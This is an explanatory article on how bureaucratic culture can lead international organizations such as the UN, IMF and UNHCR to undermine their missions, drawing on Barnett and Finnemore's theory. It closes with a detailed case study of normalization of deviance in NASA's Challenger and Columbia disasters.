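# Dysfunctional bureaucratic cultures and pathologies of international organizations

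## International bureaucracies and the sources of their authority

An international organization is a body that states set up by agreement and that has its own staff, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the International Atomic Energy Agency. The term does not cover companies or campaign groups that work across borders. States found international organizations for tasks that no government can easily manage alone, such as keeping peace between neighbours or checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Most accounts of what these organizations do start with the governments. Researchers in another tradition, which took its present shape in the late 1990s, start with the staff and study how ordinary office life can lead an organization to work against the purpose for which states created it.

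The permanent staff of an international organization is its secretariat, and the governments that belong to it are its member states. *Anchoring International Organizations in Organizational Sociology* (Badache and Kimber, 2023) calls the member states the "First UN" and the staff the "Second UN". The phrase "the UN decided" may refer to either, and anyone assigning blame has to know which.

### Who pays, votes and appoints

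Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. Fifteen members sit on the Security Council, which deals with peace and security, and five of those (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) can veto its decisions. The Secretariat runs the administration under a Secretary-General. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) also lists 15 specialized agencies, each legally independent, with its own constitution, members and budget. The Secretary-General appoints the heads of the UN's funds and programmes, such as the children's fund UNICEF, and their boards consist of member states.

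Assessed contributions, one of two forms of funding, are dues that a state accepts as a legal obligation when it joins. Under *Chapter IV* of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members. The United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* advises it to base each share broadly on capacity to pay. The regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, of which the United States owed 22 percent, China 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent. The smallest payers owe less than $40,000 and have the same vote in the Assembly as the largest, as Schaefer (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Congress. The IMF and the World Bank give bigger contributors more votes. Before the UN's founding conferences, the United States wanted similar weighted voting on the UN's budget, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the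 U.N. Scale of Assessments*, but the idea was dropped.

Voluntary contributions make up nearly three quarters of UN funding, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), and governments increasingly earmark them for particular activities. An agency that depends on earmarked contributions has less freedom than its organization chart suggests. States can also pay late or not at all. At the end of September 2026, the United States was $1.31 billion behind on its payments to the regular budget alone.

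Appointments at the top follow the same pattern. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, so any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate. By early December 2026, the Council had held ten secret straw polls on a successor to António Guterres, whose term was to end that month, without agreeing on one. Eleven of the 15 members encouraged the front-runner (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026), but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members.

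Member states have less control over the staff below the Secretary-General. Under *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, following regulations that the Assembly sets. The staff may neither seek nor receive instructions from any government, and the members undertake not to try to influence them. The Secretariat also drafts what the states vote on. In October 2026, Guterres presented the 2027 budget to the Assembly's budget committee, with further relocations of posts and the downgrading of 14 senior positions, after the Secretariat had already absorbed a cut of 3,116 posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Every member state sits on the committee, which could accept or change the proposal that the Secretariat had drafted.

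### Weber on why people obey officials

Formally, a secretariat serves the organization's member states and has a few protections. The argument that it also has power of its own goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Bureaucracy*, published after his death, describes how the modern office works. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility defined by rules. The offices form a hierarchy in which higher ones supervise lower ones and people can appeal decisions upward. Officials work from written files and keep the office's money apart from their own. They have expert training, and the job takes their full working capacity. They apply general rules, which anyone can in principle learn but which the officials know far better than the people they deal with. Such an office settles all cases of a type by the same rule, whereas a king's courtier might have granted a favour to one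 man and refused it to the next.

This is a model, and real offices fit it to varying degrees. It differs from *bureaucracy* in the everyday sense of slow, old-fashioned administration. The encyclopedia entry *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) attributes the use of Weber's name for "traditional bureaucracy" to his readers rather than to his own writing.

Weber asked why people submit to such an office. They may obey a leader because they think the leader is extraordinary, or a lord because their parents obeyed his parents. Modern people mostly obey because a properly made rule gives an official the right to decide. Weber called this rational-legal authority. It rests on impersonal rules and offices, and it survives a change of personnel. A clerk who turns down a visa application can usually justify the refusal by citing the rules, and seldom has to show that it is wise.

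Officials also know things that the rulers they serve do not. Weber compared a political ruler facing trained administrators to an amateur facing experts, and thought this was as true of parliaments as of kings. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees abolishing serfdom, they had little effect because his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

In 1999 the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore applied both points to international organizations in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*. States write an organization's mandate and vote its budget, but its staff also receive deference that no state formally grants. This deference comes from a general respect for impersonal rules and from expert authority, which an organization earns through its staff's specialized knowledge. The World Bank is their clearest case. Its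 share of the money flowing from rich countries to poor ones was never large enough to explain its influence over development policy. For decades, though, it employed many of the best-credentialed people in the field, and governments and scholars used its models and reports.

Both kinds of authority work best when people don't see them as power. Barnett and Finnemore observe that UN peacekeepers derive part of their authority from the claim that they merely carry out Security Council resolutions, and that UN officials work hard to avoid looking like the instrument of any great power. Staff rely on this authority when they choose between the interests of different parties, and they would lose some of it if they admitted to making such choices.

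The formal autonomy that states grant a secretariat may not determine how its staff behave. In *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues compared the formal autonomy of nine secretariats with their working styles. They scored autonomy from 0 to 8 on such items as the share of permanent staff, the chief's control of the agenda and the source of funding. Working style meant whether staff waited for instructions from governments or promoted policies of their own. The study found no dominant pattern of the two rising and falling together. Some secretariats with high autonomy were not especially enterprising, and those with low autonomy were not always passive. This evidence is only suggestive, because the measure of style came from interviews in which staff described themselves, and a secretariat that promotes its own policies does not necessarily get its way.

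### Classifying, fixing meanings, spreading norms

Barnett and Finnemore distinguish three ways staff use their authority. Staff classify people and situations, settle what important words mean, and spread norms, which are shared expectations about how a proper state behaves.

Exiles, displaced people, economic migrants and asylum seekers may all be living outside their country without having wanted to, but only some of them count as refugees. States wrote the refugee conventions, but the staff of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR), the UN's refugee agency, have to turn a treaty's words into rules that a field officer can apply to several hundred people at a time. E-International Relations' *Teaching International Organizations as Bureaucracies* recommends that students browse the agency's field manuals to see how many definitions this takes, such as what malnutrition is, when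 a return home is voluntary, and at what age someone becomes an "older person" with a claim to extra help. No age is a natural threshold, and someone aged 59 may go without that help because an official drew the line at 60. Barnett and Finnemore, drawing on field studies, add a less visible effect. UNHCR officials came to think of refugees as powerless by definition, and readily went on to decide about their asylum or return without asking them.

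Their example of fixing a meaning is "development". After the Second World War the word came to mean an international task, and the staff of the World Bank and similar organizations did much to define who carries it out (usually a state or an international organization) and who undergoes it (usually local people). The term expanded to include rural development, basic human needs and, later, "structural adjustment", the reshaping of a whole economy along market lines. With each addition, more of a country's domestic life became a legitimate concern of outsiders, and organizations eventually posted advisers to run monetary policy and became involved in family planning. A government could still object, but it now had to justify its objection.

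The UN helped shape norms about statehood. When states signed the UN Charter, over half the globe was under some kind of colonial rule. The Charter made universal sovereignty a goal, and the new Trusteeship Council let international officials help set the standards for what counted as a state. Other governments increasingly regarded colonial powers that tried to keep their colonies as illegitimate. The UN also promoted the norm that new states should keep their colonial borders, even where these cut through ethnic groups, and backed it with resolutions, monitoring and a peacekeeping operation in the Congo in the 1960s. States clearly played a large part too, since governments had written the Charter and many newly independent ones feared redrawn borders as much as UN officials did.

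Strong states mostly liked the categories and norms in these three examples, so perhaps the staff were only passing on what those states wanted. Barnett and Finnemore concede that this is possible. They reply that scholars who assume from the start that organizations have no independence cannot find out whether that is true. They also cite work on human rights, weapons taboos and the environment in which organizations, some of them private campaign groups, promoted policies that strong states did not at first support. I think this is a good reason to look inside organizations, but it is not yet evidence that staff made the difference in any of the three examples. Rival accounts, such as the principal-agent theory that treats organizations as the delegates of states, can also accommodate a good deal of staff independence.

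### Culture, dysfunction and pathology

Organizational culture means the rules, routines and beliefs through which staff interpret events and judge what is appropriate. Every organization has one, and large ones have several, since divisions develop their own. The term is neutral. A culture of double-checking, for example, may be why a safety agency works well. Unlike a shortage of time or information, culture shapes what staff want to achieve as well as how they go about it.

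Dysfunction is behaviour that undermines an organization's publicly stated goals, whatever its cause. Pathology is dysfunction traceable to the organization's own bureaucratic culture. Barnett and Finnemore describe five mechanisms that can produce pathology.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that states set up an agency to vaccinate children in poor countries. One year, member governments withhold half the budget, so the agency closes clinics and children die of measles. The governments caused that failure. Another year, a purchasing officer takes a bribe and buys spoiled vaccine. This failure began inside the agency, but it was caused by one person's greed, and he had to break the agency's rules to act on it.

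In the third year, everyone behaves well. The agency ships vaccine only to districts with a complete register of children, a sensible rule that earlier staff introduced to stop theft. War reaches one district and the register burns. When the district office asks for vaccine, headquarters staff refuse because the form is incomplete, and their supervisors praise them for following the rule. Measles breaks out. Only this third failure is a pathology. The staff have enough money and are not corrupt, but they have come to believe that running a vaccination programme properly means having a complete register, so the refusal looks to them like good work.

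Small changes to the story would change the diagnosis. If the member states had imposed the register rule over the staff's objections and forbidden exceptions, they would be responsible for the outbreak, no matter how faithfully the staff applied the rule. If half the purchasing department took bribes and newcomers learned that this was normal, the corruption would start to look cultural. One bad outcome proves little, because any general rule will sometimes fail. It is more useful to know whether the staff noticed the failure and whether anything in the way they worked allowed them to act on it.

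Barnett and Finnemore classify explanations of dysfunction by whether the cause is internal or external to the organization, and whether it is material or cultural. The refused budget is an external material cause. The bribe is an internal material cause, although their own example is units fighting over turf and staff. The register is an internal cultural cause. An example of an external cultural cause is states making arms-export controls multilateral because multilateral arrangements are respected, without evidence that they work best. Barnett and Finnemore admit that the categories overlap. Conflicting demands from states can give an organization a structure that later produces pathologies, which makes it hard to say whether the cause is internal or external.

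The standard throughout is the organization's publicly stated mission. This is reasonable, since staff claim authority on the ground that they accomplish what they say they do, but a failure by this standard may suit some members very well. Suppose the vaccine agency must also publish news of outbreaks, its bulletins always come out too late to be useful, and several governments with large tourist industries are quite content with this. An investigator who went straight to the habits of the bulletin's editors, without asking who had resisted a faster schedule, could easily mistake a delay that governments wanted for a bureaucratic pathology.

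Public missions are also often broad. The UN's purposes include keeping the peace and promoting human rights, and an action that serves one can damage the other, so whether a critic considers it dysfunctional depends on which purpose the critic has in mind. Judging an organization against its public mission doesn't show whether the mission was worth having. Weber thought that some set of cultural values usually stands behind a bureaucracy's technical purposes, and saw no reason to assume that those values are good. An organization with a harmful public mission would pass the test if it carried out that mission efficiently.

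## Five ways bureaucratic culture can defeat a mission

Barnett and Finnemore made a table from their two distinctions, internal or external and material or cultural. Each cell contains a body of theory that could explain why an organization works against its own goals.

| | Cause inside the organization | Cause outside the organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Material** | Bureaucratic politics: units fight over budgets, staff and turf | Realism and neoliberal institutionalism: states want the failure, or cannot agree on anything better |
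| **Cultural** | Bureaucratic culture: rules, routines and professional beliefs lead staff away from the mission | World polity model: the organization does what the wider world respects, whether or not it works |

Realists and neoliberal institutionalists both treat international organizations as tools of their member states. In their view, a secretariat often has to choose between bad and awful policies because governments have ruled out the good ones. The political scientist Robert Keohane told Barnett and Finnemore that organizations often adopt policies out of weakness rather than strength. World polity theorists look instead to the values of the surrounding world, which can conflict. An organization that tries to honour both free markets and human equality may contradict itself.

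"Pathology" covers only bureaucratic culture, the bottom-left cell of the table. Other writers use the word more loosely. In *On the Agency and Pathology of International Organizations*, Salomons (2022) drew on decades of work inside the UN and traced pathological dysfunction to unresolved struggles over control, resources and mandates between governments and the organizations they created. He also described pathologies with external causes, such as geopolitics. Much of this belongs in the table's right-hand column, so when he calls something a pathology, he does not necessarily mean that the staff were at fault.

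### From useful habits to failure

Two features that make a bureaucracy competent can also divert it from its mission. Rules and routines let staff handle familiar requests without working out each answer afresh, but people who follow a routine for years may forget its purpose. Specialization gives each official deep knowledge of a small area, but it narrows the official's view and encourages each division to develop its own beliefs. The five mechanisms arise from such habits.

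Barnett and Finnemore take the idea of the *irrationality of rationalization* from Weber. It occurs when procedures become ends in themselves and staff reshape the mission to fit them. One observer of the World Bank noticed that its operational staff kept collecting the data they had always collected and derived development goals from it, instead of choosing the goals first and then gathering the data they needed.

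Elections after civil wars are the main example. The UN's aim in these countries is presumably a peaceful, stable and just government. Its staff developed a set of tools for this, and elections became the measure of success and the signal that an operation could end. An election is easier to verify than a just government because it has a date and a result. Officials of the UN and other organizations therefore held elections even when the evidence suggested they were premature or harmful. In Bosnia, where armed forces had driven people from their homes to create ethnically uniform territory, the elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that the UN and outside powers had intervened to prevent.

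Governments had a large part in this. According to Barnett and Finnemore, both state and UN officials often acknowledged that such elections came too early. Outside governments brokered the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, which required elections in Bosnia within nine months and included a request for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to supervise them. Officials who held an early vote there were following instructions, whatever they believed about elections.

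*Bureaucratic universalism* means that staff apply one formula to places where local conditions make it wrong. Some of this is unavoidable, because an office that deals with many countries needs rules that ignore local detail. When several Asian currencies collapsed in 1997, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly the remedy it had used in Latin America. But the Asian governments had not been spending recklessly, and austerity did little to reassure investors. The IMF later admitted it had made matters worse.

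Here too, the formula had supporters outside the organization. Oyarzún Serrano (2006), in a review of Barnett and Finnemore's later book, *Rules for the World*, objected that the IMF's free-market economics was curiously close to the views of its most developed members, and that the pressure such members can apply is hard to ignore. Borrowing countries did not necessarily share that outlook, but they accepted the reforms because they needed the loans to avoid collapse.

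A second example of universalism is Yasushi Akashi's handling of Bosnia. As the UN's envoy in Cambodia, Akashi had some success with the organization's traditional neutrality, which in practice meant avoiding force and any appearance of taking sides. The UN then made him its Special Representative in Yugoslavia. In Bosnia, the Security Council had declared six towns "safe areas" for civilians. Akashi's critics argue that he was so committed to neutrality, and so slow to see how Bosnia differed from Cambodia, that he failed to defend these areas by force when force was appropriate and likely to work.

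Barnett and Finnemore base this judgement on a book by the journalist David Rieff, one of the UN's fiercest critics over Bosnia. Akashi's options also depended on what governments would supply, and a less neutral envoy would have had the same soldiers. In June 1993 the Secretary-General reported that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops. He also offered a "light option" of about 7,600, which the Security Council chose.

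*Normalization of deviance* occurs when small exceptions to a safety rule accumulate until they become normal practice. Barnett and Finnemore borrowed the idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. They knew of no research on it in international organizations, but suggested the UNHCR's gradual loosening of its rules on refugee returns as a likely case.

*Insulation* means that staff receive or absorb too little information from outside to notice that their work is failing. Professional training is one cause, because it teaches people what to value as well as how to do things. Doctors learn to put life above everything else, soldiers to sacrifice it for certain strategic objectives, and economists to value efficiency. When an organization hires many people with the same training, they can come to share a worldview that outsiders would find strange. Economists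 dominated the World Bank for much of its history, and Barnett and Finnemore cite an anthropologist's finding that its staff described Lesotho as a country with exactly the problems the Bank knew how to solve.

The other cause is that success can be hard to measure. A firm that misjudges its customers loses money, but an international organization can survive a long run of poor results if governments support it for what it represents. Staff may also deliberately suppress bad news. According to the peacekeeping scholar Jarat Chopra, the UN arranged its lessons-learned conferences after its Somalia mission so that nothing damaging to its record could emerge.

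*Cultural contestation* occurs when units with different beliefs about the mission pull an organization in contradictory directions, as in the Bosnian safe areas. Many UN officials believed that impartiality gave the organization its moral standing and its power to persuade, while its relief agencies put more weight on the duty to help people in need. Security Council resolutions allowed "all necessary means" to deliver aid and protect civilians in the safe areas, but the UN avoided anything that looked like taking sides, and its contradictory policies left civilians without adequate protection. Shashi Tharoor, a UN official closely involved in these decisions, remarked on how hard it was to make war and peace with the same people in the same place at once.

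A firm order from the top would not fully solve this. If leaders silence one unit to end the quarrel, they lose the knowledge they set it up to provide. Some of the contradiction also came from the states on the Council, which had asked for both things.

### Conditions that make the mechanisms worse

Barnett and Finnemore expect three of the mechanisms (the irrationality of rationalization, universalism and the normalization of deviance) to exist to a limited degree in every bureaucracy, because they follow from what a bureaucracy is. Any office with general rules will sometimes apply them where they don't fit, keep them for too long, or let exceptions accumulate. A vague mission, weak feedback and strong professionalism make the harm worse. These conditions can also produce insulation and cultural contestation, which an office may otherwise avoid.

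A passport office has a clear task, and applicants complain within weeks if their passports do not arrive. Its clerks come from many backgrounds, but few would defend a form on principle. A peace operation, by contrast, may have a mandate to bring stability, which soldiers, lawyers and aid workers each understand differently, so they disagree about what to do. Villagers it fails have no easy way to tell headquarters. Staff who need some sign of progress may settle for one they can count, such as an election.

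This part of the theory is plausible but hard to test, mainly because Barnett and Finnemore treat weak feedback as both a cause and an effect of insulation. Such a loop may well exist, but a researcher who finds staff ignoring bad news has observed only insulation. Showing that feedback was weak requires separate evidence, such as whether the people affected could complain and whether outsiders evaluated the work.

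### The 2004 book

Barnett and Finnemore expanded the argument in *Rules for the World* (2004). The book keeps the Weberian starting point and the claim that bureaucracies can become so obsessed with their own rules that they fail to achieve their purposes. It replaces the article's short illustrations with three long case studies, on the IMF, the UNHCR and the UN Secretariat. The Secretariat study covers the Rwandan genocide, which the article had not used to illustrate any of the five mechanisms.

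The book adds delegated and moral authority to rational-legal and expert authority. An organization has delegated authority when states hand it tasks they cannot carry out themselves, and it gains moral authority by presenting itself as an impartial defender of the community's interests. The book also describes a "zone of discretion", the room that staff have to act in areas where states are weak, even when governments try to restrict them.

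The zone of discretion should help in assigning blame, since staff can only be responsible for choices they were able to make. Oyarzún Serrano was not convinced that the case studies had settled who was to blame. She accepted that the UNHCR and the Secretariat had clearly failed, but thought member states might have had no interest in situations that did not affect them directly.

### Overlap and prediction

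The mechanisms overlap. The 1999 article attributes the failure to defend the Bosnian safe areas both to universalism on Akashi's part and to a clash between neutrality and humanitarian aid. Both explanations may be correct, and Barnett and Finnemore expect the mechanisms to "interact and feed on each other", but the explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem was that Akashi misread Bosnia, the UN should have sent someone who knew the region. That would not have resolved a conflict between neutrality and protection, because the new person would have inherited the same contradictory instructions.

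Staff rotation raises a similar difficulty. Salomons recommends moving staff between functions and locations to give them perspective, which might well reduce insulation. But rotation could also encourage staff to apply lessons from one mission too readily to another. Barnett and Finnemore point out that many people who had worked in Cambodia went on to Bosnia or Somalia, on the assumption that what they had learned would apply there.

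The theory explains failures more easily than it predicts them, because someone who starts from a failure can nearly always find a mechanism to match it. If a mission fails, an investigator can blame the irrationality of rationalization when staff held to a rule, or normalization of deviance when they relaxed it. Had the imaginary vaccine agency waived its register rule year after year until thieves emptied the stores, its failure could have been classed as normalization of deviance.

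The peacekeeping examples have this weakness because Barnett and Finnemore blame old habits in a new setting for opposite errors. In the 1990s the UN sent peacekeepers into civil wars because no alternative was available in sufficient numbers. These soldiers were trained to stand between two national armies that had consented to their presence. Some observers say they brought the equipment and attitudes of wars between states and behaved too aggressively. Akashi's critics, however, accuse him of using too little force.

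People can sometimes predict which error a particular bureaucratic habit will cause. Some UN staff, state officials and scholars worried that peacekeepers would carry their old skills and attitudes into domestic conflicts without adjusting them. An analyst who knew Akashi's record in Cambodia could have guessed that he would be reluctant to use force in Bosnia. Such predictions require knowledge of the particular habit and place, which the general list of five mechanisms does not provide.

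Barnett and Finnemore reply that they never offered laws of the form "if X happens, then Y must follow". They compare their work to the discovery of DNA's structure, which made it possible to explain how heredity and disease work but did not predict any one person's illness. They call the link between the mechanisms and failure "probabilistic, not deterministic", and whether a mission fails depends on the conditions.

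The reply is reasonable, but a claim about probability needs evidence about successes as well as failures, and Barnett and Finnemore mostly chose examples of failure. To show that a vague mission, weak feedback and a dominant profession raise the risk, researchers would also have to look for organizations that had all three and did well, and for others that had none and still failed. Akashi's career allows a very small comparison of this kind. He followed much the same rule of neutrality in Cambodia and Bosnia with different results, so neutrality alone cannot explain the failure in Bosnia.

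### Pathology or power game?

Some scholars would drop the word "pathology". Zamudio González and Arellano Gault (2011), in *Más allá de las patologías de la burocracia* ("Beyond the pathologies of bureaucracy"), pointed out that organization studies had abandoned this way of thinking more than 40 years earlier. The sociologist Robert Merton had argued in the 1940s that officials trained to follow rules may come to treat the rules as ends. Philip Selznick had shown how the parts of an organization develop goals of their own. According to Zamudio González and Arellano Gault, neither explained why people would persist in self-defeating behavior. If each failure led to stricter rules, and stricter rules led to further failure, bureaucracies everywhere should have collapsed.

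The French sociologist Michel Crozier offered an explanation for bureaucratic rigidity in the 1960s, after studying a government accounting office and three plants of the state tobacco monopoly. Rules governed almost everything in the plants, but machine breakdowns remained unpredictable. People who controlled this kind of uncertainty could use it to bargain, while others used the formal rules to protect themselves. When the rules failed, the usual response was to write more detailed ones, which left new gaps to fight over. On this account, rigid behaviour is part of a fairly stable settlement between groups pursuing their interests sensibly enough, rather than a pathology.

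Zamudio González and Arellano Gault also accuse the pathology school of misreading Weber. His model of bureaucracy was an "ideal type", a deliberate exaggeration to compare with real offices. He thought the differences between the two were the most interesting thing to study, so it makes little sense to treat them as defects.

This second criticism is partly misplaced, because Barnett and Finnemore judge an organization by its public mission and do not require it to resemble Weber's model. Conduct that is rational for the staff can also leave children without vaccine. Barnett and Finnemore's account of insulation at least partly explains why such conduct persists, since an organization with no competitors may never face consequences for its mistakes. Organization scholars have seldom studied international organizations. Zamudio González and Arellano Gault found only 31 articles on them in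 11 leading journals of the field over 20 years.

Crozier's argument is more troubling for individual diagnoses. If officials keep a useless rule because it protects their position, the cause is internal but material, and the case belongs under bureaucratic politics. Some cases may not fit either cell neatly. Badache and Kimber describe research by a colleague, Christian, on cynicism among UN Secretariat staff. Cynicism helped them cope with failure in their daily work, but it could also hamper reform. Cynical officials have presumably noticed that things are going wrong, so they are not well described as insulated, and they are unlikely to mistake a procedure for the mission.

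To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know what staff believed and what they were free to do. The diagnosis of pathology fails, or at least weakens, if the minutes show that officials proposed a better course and governments refused it. It also weakens if staff privately admitted that a rule was pointless but protected them from blame, or if their behaviour changed suddenly after the criteria for promotion changed, since beliefs formed over a career should fade more slowly. If another organization with quite different rules and professions failed in the same way under the same governments, culture probably mattered little. For Akashi, the important evidence would be his requests and refusals. The cultural explanation is much stronger if he turned down force that governments were willing to supply and gave neutrality as his reason. If he asked for force and governments refused,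 Bosnia is a poor example of universalism.

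## How exceptions to safety rules become normal

The detailed evidence for the normalization of deviance comes from a national organization, NASA, the US space agency. Vaughan developed the concept in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain why NASA kept launching space shuttles with a part that its engineers knew was being damaged. The shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Investigators then collected more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and conducted 160 interviews. Vaughan used these records to reconstruct what engineers and managers had believed at each decision before the accident.

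### The booster joint

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each one from stacked steel segments. Putty and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, kept the burning gas from escaping at each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the disaster to the lowest of these joints on the right booster. Under the design standard, hot gas should never have touched the rings, and the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint if the primary failed.

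Engineers had reason to doubt the backup before any shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, which loosened the secondary ring. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol thought the gap would cause no serious trouble. In 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers reclassified the joint as a part that had no dependable backup and could destroy the vehicle if it failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

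The other half of the standard had already failed on the second flight, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded 0.053 inch of a primary ring little more than a quarter of an inch thick. Nobody raised this at the review before the next flight. After two joints were damaged in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inch, and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed. NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", which permitted erosion up to 0.090 inch with a safety margin of about 5 percent.

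In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Gas blew past primary rings and, for the first time, heated a secondary one. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely, and that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inch, almost twice the supposed maximum, and then eroded the secondary ring.

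Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", which obliged reviewers to deal with the problem before every flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Engineers blamed the April failure on a leak test that had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal, and they doubled the pressure. But people at both NASA and Thiokol knew that the test also blew holes in the putty, through which gas could reach the rings. The Presidential Commission found that as NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent.

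According to the commission's flight-by-flight table, hot gas had reached an O-ring in a segment or nozzle joint on 14 of the 23 earlier missions whose boosters NASA recovered.

### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch in Florida was about 26°F (−3°C). In a teleconference that evening, they told NASA that cold rubber would seal more slowly and recommended waiting until the joints reached 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for delay, admitted he could not quantify the danger. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

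Thiokol's staff left the line for half an hour to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their case until they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it had somehow ended up trying to prove that it wasn't. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the dispute.

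Nobody on the call had a proper analysis of temperature. The managers compared only the flights with damage and saw no pattern among them. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage to the joints between segments on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan initially expected to write about misconduct, but she gave up that hypothesis after 13 months, when three supposed rule violations she had picked for close study turned out to comply with NASA's rules (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). A waiver, for example, was a signed record of an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked the commission, also appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle components, because NASA required engineers to judge whether the risks they could not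 remove were tolerable.

She found the same sequence before successive launches. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it, and officially accepted the risk, and the launch went ahead. The next time, they compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted, so the limit of acceptable damage shifted without anyone proposing a large change.

Vaughan gives three reasons why nobody stopped this. First, the working group's precedents built up a shared belief that the joint was safe. Second, decisions by the White House and Congress had left NASA short of money and dependent on a fast launch schedule, and its engineers, like most engineers, regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as part of the job. Third, hierarchy and specialization hid how serious the problem was, even though everyone knew it existed. Vaughan calls this "structural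 secrecy". After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Marshall's reviewers saw an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature, while headquarters saw a one-page chart that left it out.

The process can start wherever there is an explicit rule. Someone makes an exception for a stated reason, no harm follows immediately, and colleagues begin to judge new cases against the exception. As staff who remember the original rule leave, newcomers learn the exception as normal practice. Turnover seems to have mattered less at NASA than the other conditions. Mulloy arrived in November 1982, a year after the first damage in flight, yet he could still tell the commission that the original designers had expected no erosion. Ray had worked on the joint since 1977.

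Treating exceptions as normal differs from both recklessness and secret rule-breaking. NASA grounded shuttles for problems it considered dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, and the booster engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. Officials also signed and filed their exceptions. However, the commission found no mention of the 1985 launch constraint or its waivers in the flight review documents, which slightly blurs the distinction from secret rule-breaking.

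Normalization is hard to distinguish from the justified revision of a bad rule. Engineers often set limits before they have any experience, and some limits prove too strict. A sound revision rests on a testable explanation, which people abandon if it proves wrong. NASA had such an explanation, a calculation that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inch. When a ring lost 0.171 inch, engineers found a special cause and NASA kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why this had not made him doubt the similar calculation for the joints between segments. He answered that those joints already had the high-pressure leak test.

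### How little 24 safe flights prove

The 24 successful flights that Mulloy cited were weak evidence that the joint was safe. If a flaw destroyed 2 percent of flights, and each flight were independent of the others, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would be 0.98^24, or about 62 percent. NASA would therefore probably have had a perfect record even with a flaw that dangerous. A flawless joint would be certain to produce the same record, so the record is only about 1.6 times (1/0.62) as likely with a flawless joint as with the flawed one.

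Even a flaw that destroyed one flight in ten would have about an 8 percent chance of causing no losses in 24 flights. For a flaw that destroyed 2 percent of flights, NASA would have needed 149 flights to bring the chance of a clean run below 5 percent, and the shuttle programme flew only 135 in total. The same calculation applies to anyone who looks for rare failures in a short series of trials, including the bodies that test AI systems.

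NASA's engineers had better evidence than a count of safe returns, because they could examine the recovered rings. But a safe return also changed how they interpreted the damage. Vaughan describes signals that were mixed (a damaged flight, a repair, then several clean flights), weak (damage from a cause that seemed unlikely to recur) or so frequent that they became routine. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared flying with such damage to Russian roulette, in which each survival becomes a reason to lower the standard a little. Vaughan thinks the comparison is unfair, since the engineers relied on calculations and tests as well as luck. Still, reviewers often dismissed new erosion simply because it was within the range seen on earlier flights, all of which had returned.

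### *Columbia*

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth. During the launch, a piece of foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept it. "We were comfortable with it," the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, said a few days after the accident. He held up a piece of foam and said he doubted that it could have been the cause.

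The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported later that year, gave the organizational causes as much weight as the foam. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that the board found NASA had never repaired the organizational faults behind *Challenger*. The Presidential Commission had asked for a central safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, funded by the activities it was supposed to check. After an initial increase, budgets fell again, while NASA had a new schedule to meet for the International Space Station. NASA cut its safety staff and gave more of the work to contractors. As successful flights accumulated, the cuts began to look harmless. The board held the White House and Congress partly responsible, along with NASA's leaders.

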